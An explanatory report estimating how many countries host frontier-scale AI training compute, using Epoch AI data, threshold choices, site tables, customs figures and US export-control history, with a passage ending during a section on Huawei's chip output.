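# How many states will host frontier-scale AI training compute

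## What it means for a state to host frontier-scale training compute

Companies train the most advanced AI models, called frontier models, in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The United States and China host most of this capacity today. It is unclear whether they will remain the only two states where anyone can train a frontier model, or whether many others will join them by 2030. The answer depends partly on chips, money and electricity, and partly on what counts as a host.

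Arms-control planners care about the number because some prominent proposals for limiting advanced AI start from a bargain between two powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines a milder deal between the two, under which each country could start a run above a set size only after declaring it and accepting monitoring. He treats the two-party form as a simplification because a working regime would also need help from other states that host chips.

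In bilateral verification, two states check each other's compliance directly, without an international inspectorate. Under New START, for example, the nuclear treaty in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026, each side could make 18 on-site inspections a year (US State Department, Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an international institution is most needed where three or more states must cooperate under complicated rules, so planners would want to know early whether there will be two hosts or ten.

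### Training runs and their units

A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The developer starts with a network whose parameters, the many numbers inside it, are more or less random. The chips run batches of data through the network, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this until the developer stops the run. Inference is the later use of the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

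Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is a total, like kilometers driven, while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. Regulators have used the total to decide which models deserve attention. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

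The speed of a whole site is usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's rated speed. A common unit is necessary because Google and Amazon fill many of their data centers with chips they designed themselves.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a real run spend time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of the rated speed (their utilization). Let the run last 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then:

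100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is thirty times the EU's threshold and three times the American one. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that only two publicly available models had passed 10^26 as of April 2025. The result is proportional to each input, and the utilization and run length are assumptions. At 30% utilization for 60 days, the same chips would perform half as much computation.

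The rated speed also needs checking, because the H100 has several. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, the speeds are half as high, according to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet. The ordinary 16-bit speed is therefore about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second, the rate used in the sum above, and the ordinary 8-bit speed is about 1.98 × 10^15.

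The research organization Epoch AI, which tracks AI data centers, bases its H100e on the 8-bit rate. Its *Methodology* explains that, as far as its researchers know, most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. At that rate and the same utilization, the 90-day run comes to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A compute figure without a number format is therefore uncertain by a factor of two. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* avoids the choice by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, which gives the H100 a score of about 15,800 in either format. Estimates of the same site can therefore differ slightly between authors, depending on its chips.

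Electricity is a cruder measure, but outsiders can estimate it. IT power is the electrical power that a data center's computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. The whole facility typically draws 20 to 50% more. Epoch AI often estimates IT power from satellite images by counting cooling units and their fans. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts (MW), not counting the rest of the servers and the network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, built by the AI company xAI, needed about 300 MW in March 2025, when it held 200,000 chips.

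Ranking sites by power gives a different order than ranking them by computing speed, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. In Epoch AI's data, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, a newer xAI site in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100e with 946 MW. DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is fifth by IT power, at 473 MW, but is not in the top five by H100e, so a ranking by megawatts would overstate Malaysia's position.

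### Why a large stock of chips is not enough

A stock of chips' suitability for training depends largely on the connections between them. All the chips in a training run work on one model and must repeatedly combine their updates to its parameters, so a slow link can delay thousands of them. An H100's fast link to neighboring chips carries 900 gigabytes per second, about seven times as much as its standard connection. Inference is easier to spread across locations because a small group of chips can handle each request. Harack and colleagues cite calculations in which inference needs very little bandwidth to the outside world. Inference also tolerates less precise numbers, and Epoch AI expects it to run in formats such as 4-bit integers. A country could therefore have chips running chatbots in dozens of cities and still be unable to train a frontier model.

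Frontier-scale training compute means enough AI chips, networked for joint use, to train a model comparable to the most advanced of its time. Public data are better on the number of chips than on whether they are networked. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator, but it warns that the buildings may not be networked together. A large H100e figure is therefore good evidence of a training site, but not proof.

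Daley points out that reasoning models, which compute at length before they answer, can gain new abilities without a new training run. He still thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term, because a large run requires chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is complete.

### Host, owner, user and developer

A training run involves several parties, which need not belong to the same country. The host state is the state where the chips are located. For the original Colossus site, now called Colossus 1, that is the United States. The owner of the chips is xAI, now part of SpaceX. The user is the firm that runs work on them. This was also xAI until Anthropic, a rival AI company, agreed to rent the entire site of about 300,000 H100e, a deal described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal changed the user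 but not the host state. The developer is the firm that designs and trains the model, so for any model that Anthropic trains there, Anthropic is both user and developer.

The user and the developer can also be different companies. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, Microsoft operates the chips, and OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control.

American parties fill every role at Colossus 1. If the same building were in Malaysia under the same contracts, only the host state would change. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues caution that the location of an AI supercomputer does not necessarily determine who uses it.

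The host is nonetheless the easiest of these parties for an outsider to identify. Satellite images show cooling equipment, backup generators and substations, but rental arrangements are often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot say who uses a site or how much of it. Harack and colleagues note that a host state also has power over a facility, even one under foreign control, because it can restrict which equipment and people reach the site and can ultimately seize it by force.

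### Counting host states

A state counts as a host if its largest operating site exceeds a set threshold. A threshold is necessary because nearly every country has a few AI chips. Verification plans make a similar distinction. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which inspectors would first exclude all compute that could not support a large training run, sparing its owners the burden of verification, and then check how the rest is used.

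The rule uses a state's largest site rather than its national total because a training run needs chips that work together. This makes it vulnerable to decentralized training, in which developers spread a run over many distant data centers. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) already treats its growing success as a difficulty for inspections. If decentralized training becomes routine at the frontier, ten medium-sized sites could do the work of one very large one, and the rule would miss states it should include.

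The threshold can be fixed, meaning it stays at one amount of compute, or moving, meaning it is a fraction of the compute at the world's largest site at the time. The table applies both to invented figures for five countries at two dates three years apart.

| | Largest site, year 1 (H100e) | Largest site, year 4 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Country B | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |
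| Country C | 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Country D | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Country E | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| **Hosts, fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e** | **2** | **4** |
| **Hosts, moving threshold of 25% of the largest site** | **2** | **2** |

In year 1 the fixed and moving bars are both 100,000 H100e, a quarter of the size of A's site. By year 4 the moving bar has risen to a million. C and D have passed the fixed bar but fallen further below the moving one, with C going from 15% of the size of A's site to 12.5%, and D from 7.5% to under 4%. The number of hosts has therefore doubled under the fixed bar but not changed under the moving one. If A's site had grown to 6 million H100e, B would no longer have counted as a host under the moving bar, even though its site had grown eightfold.

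The choice of fraction matters as much. In both years of the invented data, three states count as hosts at 10% and all five do at 1%. Pilz and colleagues include AI supercomputers in their dataset if they have at least 1% of the leading system's capacity, which suits a broad survey. A 1% threshold based on Colossus 2 would admit a site of about 11,000 H100e, which would need more than two years to complete the 90-day run worked out above.

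Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. The leading data centers had only about 100,000 H100e in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a threshold at that level would have identified the frontier then. The same threshold is now 9% of Colossus 2's capacity. Kumar and Manning found the same effect when they forecast the number of AI models above various training thresholds. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from roughly 30 in April 2025. Under a relative threshold, which counts models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. These numbers do not carry over to states, since one company can release several models, but the difference between fixed and relative thresholds does.

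The choice of threshold depends on the purpose. A treaty that bans training runs above a set FLOP figure calls for counting states against a fixed threshold, since every state with enough compute to exceed it could break the rule. Identifying which states could keep pace with the leaders requires a moving threshold. Even a fixed threshold can stop serving its purpose because, as Daley observes, more efficient algorithms may let a run below it produce the capability it was supposed to prevent.

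Whether a state counts as a host is separate from its share of world compute, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a sixth invented country, F, has 500,000 H100e spread evenly across twenty sites. That is 5% of a world total of 10 million, but F is not a host state because none of its 25,000-H100e sites reaches the fixed bar of 100,000. Three years later, the world total is 40 million and F has added one campus of 500,000 H100e. Its share has halved to 2.5%, but the new campus clears the fixed bar and would also clear a moving bar set at 10% of country A's largest site. The number of host states would rise by one even if the leading country's share rose from 70% to 80% over the same period.

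## Where AI chips and data centers are today

Researchers have looked for the world's AI chips by listing where cloud companies rent them out, collecting public reports of large clusters, tracking shipments through customs, and finding data centers in satellite images. The data on clusters, shipments and satellite images all indicate that the United States has a large lead. Estimates for China differ much more, with its share of the world's AI compute published as 5%, 10%, 11% or 15%.

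A country can have more AI compute than another without having a larger site. China almost certainly has more AI compute than Malaysia, but the largest known site outside the United States is in Malaysia.

### What cloud companies rent out

A census by University of Oxford researchers covers cloud regions, the groups of data centers that a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft sells as a single location. Of the 225 regions in the census, 132 offered chips specialized for AI work. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips of a kind that companies use for training.

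That is a very low bar for a host state. A country counts if customers can rent the right type of chip there, whether the provider has a few hundred or a hundred thousand. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilization, 1,000 H100e would take about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The census also leaves out sites that companies build for their own models, since nobody sells those as cloud regions. So companies can rent training chips in roughly 24 countries, but far fewer of those countries have enough chips for a frontier run.

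### Clusters in public reports

Pilz and colleagues took their national shares from a dataset of large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100). According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the researchers who built the dataset searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" from 2019 to 2025 and had the language model GPT-4o pick out the systems that the articles mentioned. They added systems from the Top500 list of supercomputers, the MLPerf benchmark and GPU rental marketplaces, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. The dataset now has more than 500 entries, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

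In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, and Pilz and colleagues put China second with 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long run large scientific supercomputers, had only small shares. Epoch AI attributes the shift largely to the growing dominance of big technology companies, most of them American.

These shares cover only operating clusters. The dataset also includes planned ones, but counting them would badly distort the shares. For example, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is listed at a very rough estimate of 20 million H100e, more than the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI gave for the whole world when it launched its registry of data centers.

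The method can find only clusters that somebody has written about. In notes to its charts of the data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters. The dataset also misses clusters in other countries, and if it misses a larger proportion of American clusters than of Chinese ones, the 15% estimate of China's share is too high.

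### Shipments through customs

Customs records usually cover shipments even when the buyer doesn't announce them. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an explorer that combines these records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, nearly twice their 10% in the cluster dataset. The dates differ, but the comparison suggests that public reports miss a good deal of compute outside the United States and China.

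The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's results, puts it at roughly 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The yearly figures are second-hand, but they are compatible with Epoch AI's overall figure of 72% for the four and a half years, because the companies have bought so much more compute recently that the last eighteen months weigh heavily in the average.

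Customs data also have gaps. They show where a shipment entered, but the chips may be running elsewhere a year later. The two countries in a trade may also report different amounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Whether an estimate places those chips in Malaysia or China would depend on which country's records it uses.

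### Why estimates of China's share differ

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a website's reworking of the GPU clusters data, gives 10.8% for China and 77.6% for the United States.

| China's share | Date | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Epoch AI |
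| About 10% | 2022 to mid-2026 | Chips that China has imported or made | Epoch AI |
| 10.8% | Not given | Clusters in China, from 482 with a known location and performance | Visuals for Humans |
| 15% | May 2025 | Clusters in China, from the public reports behind the dataset | Pilz and colleagues |

The 10.8% and the 15% come from the same dataset, so most of the difference must come from the date and the choice of clusters. Users have to choose which clusters to count because the dataset marks some entries as uncertain and others as possible duplicates. A few large entries can move China's share by several percentage points. The 10.8% does not support the customs estimate, which happens to be close but rests on different evidence.

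The 5% is lower partly because it counts chips by owner. If a Chinese company installs its own chips in Malaysia, they count toward China by ownership and toward Malaysia by location. A foreign company's chips in Shanghai count toward China only by location. Counting by user would give another figure. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access to chips abroad accounted for roughly a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026.

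Smuggling may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. This range covers only chips and servers that physically entered the country, and the ownership estimate excludes them all. China's 5% share of a world stock of 15 million H100e is 750,000. The world total already includes the smuggled chips as sales to someone else, so adding them to China's stock raises its share to about 7% on the low estimate and about 16% on the high one. This calculation is rough because the world stock was growing quickly, but smuggling alone could explain the gap between 5% and 15%.

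China looks stronger when compute is measured in gigawatts or numbers of chips than in H100e. It received about 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in Hebei province, has about 213,000 H20s, according to Epoch AI's registry, as republished by Globaia (2026). The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, so these chips amount to only 32,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. Yet the site has 169 MW of IT power, enough for about 200,000 H100e at the efficiency of Colossus 2.

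Of these figures, the customs estimate comes closest to measuring the chips on Chinese territory, and it does not depend on public disclosure. About 10% is therefore the best single figure for China's share, though 15% is possible if the higher smuggling estimates are right. The American share varies less with the method and is 72 to 78% in all the estimates by location.

### Sites in satellite images

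The most current source on individual sites is Epoch AI's registry of AI data centers. Its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases, then find them in satellite images and check any permits the owners have filed. They estimate a site's IT power from its cooling units. A model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates each unit's capacity from its type and features such as the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then infer the type of chip from what the owner had recently bought, allowing three months between sale and installation.

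A site in southern Norway illustrates the last steps. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has 42 MW of IT power there. Epoch AI assumes that the chips are Nvidia B200s. Each needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and networking, so the site can run about 20,100 of them. A B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so the total is about 51,000 H100e.

Epoch AI checked its cooling model against a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers with two fans each, for which the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The estimates are usually less exact. Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI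 once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model does not currently cover them.

Epoch AI's data center registry began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. *AI Data Centers* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports 75 sites as of August 4, 2026, and by November 30 the registry had 99, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated on November 6 that the registry covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. Most of the sites are still American, including 15 in Texas, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to make the coverage more balanced.

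A count of host states can be correct even if the data omit half the world's compute, as long as the missing sites are in countries already counted. Ten more American sites would not change the count, but one large site in a country with no entry would add a host. Counting from the original 13 sites would have given one host state, only because Epoch AI had not yet looked abroad.

The gaps are probably larger where local authorities do not publish permits. Substations could help analysts recognize a data center, but in China they are often indoors. Epoch AI also mostly limits the registry to data centers that started operating in 2024 or later, so it can miss older ones converted to AI. Such a conversion can be visible from above. At Zhangbei, which the registry does include, Alibaba added cooling units to existing buildings during 2024 and 2025. In December 2025, snow in some of the fan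 openings suggested that those units were not yet running.

The registry also changes quickly. On November 27, 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at the 1.11 million H100e mentioned earlier and ranked it second by power. Three days later, it listed the site at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which made it first by both measures. By then, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, at 676 MW, had replaced DayOne Nusajaya in the top five by power.

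### The largest operating site in each country

The table shows the size of the largest operating site known from public estimates in each of five countries, as a percentage of Colossus 2 on November 30. The figures outside the United States are minimums, because analysts may have missed larger sites in those countries. Countries not in the table may also have sites of similar size.

| Country | Site | H100e | Share of Colossus 2's H100e | IT power | Share of Colossus 2's IT power | Date |
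|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 100% | 1,246 MW | 100% | November 30, 2026 |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya | 584,000 | 40% | 473 MW | 38% | October 2, 2026 (projected) |
| China | Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 5.5% | 170 MW | 14% | August 18, 2026 |
| Norway | CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | 3.4% | 42 MW | 3.4% | July 27, 2025 |
| Australia | Southgate Melbourne | 46,000 | 3.2% | 41 MW | 3.3% | August 9, 2026 (projected) |

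DayOne Nusajaya has more IT power than any Chinese site in the registry. In the November 27 ranking, only four sites were above it, all American. It almost certainly has more compute than the Chinese sites as well. Epoch AI believes it uses Nvidia H100s and B300s, and it has about 1,230 H100e per megawatt, compared with roughly 480 at Horinger and 190 at Zhangbei. A Chinese site with less power than Nusajaya would therefore need chips more than two and a half times as efficient as Horinger's to match its compute.

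The Malaysian figure is partly a projection. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) puts the site at 240 MW and 282,000 H100e in January 2026, with six buildings in operation. Four more looked mostly complete in April. Epoch AI allowed three months for construction and another three for the owner to bring the buildings to full capacity, and counted all four as operating from October 2. The latest satellite image on record is from March 27. If the four buildings are late, Nusajaya has about half the compute in the table, which is still more than three times Horinger's. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and the size of the campus does not prove that a single network connects them all.

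Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 that August, as Huawei opened more buildings. The evidence includes small details, such as colored streaks over the cooling towers in satellite images, which suggested that the fans were turning, and cars parked in front of one building. The chips are Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by the area's reported occupancy rate, about 76%.

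On November 6, Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. That matches the 1.11 million H100e that Epoch AI still gave for Colossus 2 later that month. Measured against the newer figure of 1.475 million, Horinger's share is only 5.5%. Epoch AI expects another building, already structurally complete, to raise Horinger to 104,000 H100e in late December. A further building, now under construction, could bring the total to 141,000 in early 2028, which would still be just under 10% of Colossus 2's present capacity.

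With the threshold at 50% of the largest site, or about 738,000 H100e, only the United States qualifies as a host. The five largest sites are all American, and the second through fifth range from 769,000 to 1.02 million H100e. On November 27, Malaysia would also have qualified, because its Nusajaya site had 53% of the compute then on record for Colossus 2. Malaysia no longer qualifies, although its site has not changed, and an error by a factor of 1.4 could put it back above the threshold.

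At the 10% threshold, or about 148,000 H100e, the known hosts are the United States and Malaysia. This result is more robust, because Malaysia would still pass with only the six buildings that were operating in January, and China would still fall short if Horinger were 1.4 times as large as Epoch AI estimates. Ranking the sites by IT power instead would add China as a third host, since Horinger's 170 MW is more than 10% of Colossus 2's 1,246 MW.

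A fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e gives the same two hosts today, and China would join them if Horinger's next building opens on schedule. A treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP would need a much lower threshold. At the 8-bit rate and 40% utilization, a 90-day run of that size takes about 16,000 H100e. All five sites have more than that, and they would still have enough at the slower 16-bit rate. Norway and Australia would therefore count as hosts under such a treaty if the chips at each site can work together, although each country's known site is less than 4% as large as Colossus 2. Smaller sites elsewhere could add more countries.

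China's failure to meet the 10% bar is the most doubtful of these results. If China has 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%, China has about 14% as much as the United States. If Chinese operators also concentrated their chips as heavily as American operators do, their largest site would have about 200,000 H100e, about 14% as much as Colossus 2, and China would meet the bar.

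Either such a site exists and Epoch AI has not found it, or Chinese operators spread their chips more thinly. ChinaTalk offers some support for thinner spreading, reporting that the chips Chinese companies rent abroad are in much larger clusters than the chips China makes itself. But Horinger clearly holds only a small part of China's compute, so another Chinese site could well be larger. Globaia's copy of the registry implies that the sites it lists held about 13.9 million H100e in early September. If this was 44% of the world's compute, as Epoch AI estimated later that month, the world had about 32 million H100e and China about 3 million. Nusajaya alone would then hold nearly 2% of the world's compute, while Horinger and Zhangbei together would hold less than 4% of China's. The rest of China's chips are at other sites, perhaps including a Huawei campus in Wuhu that Epoch AI also tracks.

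## The case that two countries will keep almost all of it

By the customs estimate, the United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI describes the two as "far ahead of everyone else" in AI development. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports a common argument that US limits on chip exports to most countries hardly matter, because the United States and its close allies already have most of the world's AI data centers. CSIS replies that this argument understates the harm to countries such as Malaysia and India, which had large plans of their own.

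The case for lasting concentration is that American companies outspend everyone else, get scarce chips first, and can expand most easily where they already have sites. The US government can also refuse chips to many of the countries that might catch up. China is the exception because it makes its own chips, so it can stay in second place even if the US refuses to supply it.

### Spending

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. These shares count chips by owner, not location, but they show which companies have been able to pay for them.

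A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimates that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese companies. The commenter also thinks that CloudMatrix, a Huawei system of 384 linked chips, is about half as cost-efficient as what American companies can buy. Multiplying the two figures gives the Americans eight to ten times as much new computing power. The estimate is informal, and it overstates the gap to the extent that Chinese companies manage to buy Nvidia chips. Still, it is close to the customs data, in which the United States has about seven times as much compute as China.

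The cost gap may be wider than the commenter thinks. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. At those prices, the B300 is rated for 3.4 times as many operations per dollar, although the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese AI firms also have less revenue to reinvest. The six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

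Governments elsewhere could afford a large site, at least once. CSIS priced 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, the chips for a site a tenth the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $3.7 billion, which many states could afford. The chips for a site half its size would cost about $18 billion. Neither figure includes buildings or power.

Keeping up is harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a government bought the same amount of compute every year, its share of new capacity would halve about every nine months. Under a moving threshold, it could become a host with one big purchase and lose that status within a few years.

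### Who gets scarce chips first

AI chips are scarce partly because the memory they use is scarce. Most leading chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI assumes in its forecasts that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. Even so, Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because memory is expensive and hard to get. A supplier that cannot fill every order has good reason to serve its largest repeat customers first, and most of those are American.

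Google has a further advantage because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs worth about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

US law gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, began to review applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the rule, exports may not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, so China can get at most a third of what the two countries buy. These conditions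 do not put buyers in France or India behind American ones, so they help explain a gap between the United States and China but not why other countries would fail to become hosts.

### The pull of existing sites, staff and customers

A developer that wants to train a larger model usually gains more by adding chips to an existing campus than by putting them in another country, because chips on one campus can share a fast network. The added chips can also use the campus's existing staff, power connections and contracts. This favors countries that already have large sites. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that North America had about four times as much planned data center capacity through 2027 as either the Asia-Pacific region or Europe and the Middle East combined.

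Nvidia's customers reinforce its lead by helping it improve its products. Frontier AI companies push its chips to their limits and find faults in its software, which Nvidia fixes, and their work also guides the design of its next chips. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei, but that this process has barely begun. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

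Malaysia's growth is evidence that existing data centers don't strongly attract new ones. The country had only about 100 MW of data center capacity in 2023, according to CSIS, and DayOne Nusajaya alone now has more than that. CSIS expects cloud companies to go where power is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer incentives. A company keeps its experience and customer relationships when it builds abroad, so these are better reasons to expect American ownership than American location.

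### The AI Diffusion rule and what replaced it

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to turn the existing concentration into policy with the AI Diffusion Framework (usually called the AI Diffusion rule). BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives one aim as reducing the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters. The rule sorted countries into what commentators called three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts about 120 countries under the caps.

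| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No cap for companies based in tier 1 |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100e per country through 2027, with exceptions |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes | BIS would normally refuse a license |

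The caps had large exceptions. A tier 2 government could double its country's cap by making promises to the United States. A company that met strict security requirements could also get an allowance separate from the country's cap, and that allowance rose to about 320,000 H100e by 2027.

Under the rule reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American cloud companies could get a general authorization to build abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter of it outside tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country outside tier 1.

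These limits would have constrained national shares more than the number of host states. A company with 10 million H100e could have placed 700,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Nusajaya holds now and nearly half as many as Colossus 2. Even the basic cap of 50,000 H100e could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month if all the chips were at one site and ran at the 8-bit rate with 40% utilization. To stop tier 2 countries from training frontier models, the rule therefore needed a separate provision, which barred authorized companies from training the most advanced closed models outside tier 1, or for customers based outside it, without BIS permission.

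CSIS argued that the rule might backfire. It named Malaysia as the country with the most to lose, and noted that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably exceed the 7% limit. It worried more that tier 2 countries would respond by building an AI industry less dependent on Washington, with the help of open Chinese models. That could have given more countries a reason to host frontier compute, when the rule was meant to keep the number of hosts low.

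None of this happened, because the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier. Older controls still applied. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* lists license requirements for China, most of the Middle East, and Chinese companies anywhere.

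The formal repeal came only with a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries already needed licenses for advanced chips, and the rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

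The new rule does not limit the share of their compute that American companies may place abroad. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), companies with an American parent do not need a license in the five added countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. A Malaysian or Chinese buyer in Johor Bahru now needs US approval, but Microsoft or Oracle could build a frontier-scale site there without it. US export policy is therefore still a strong reason to expect American companies to own most chips, but a much weaker reason to expect those chips to be in the United States.

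### China's own chips

China has a chip industry that can supply large data centers without American approval. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much slower, so the gap in computing power is larger, with Huawei producing the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's share is under 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

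Memory is the main bottleneck. Before the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it, and Epoch AI expects the last of these to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Half use slower memory of another kind, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI has estimated what Huawei could make in later years with different supplies:

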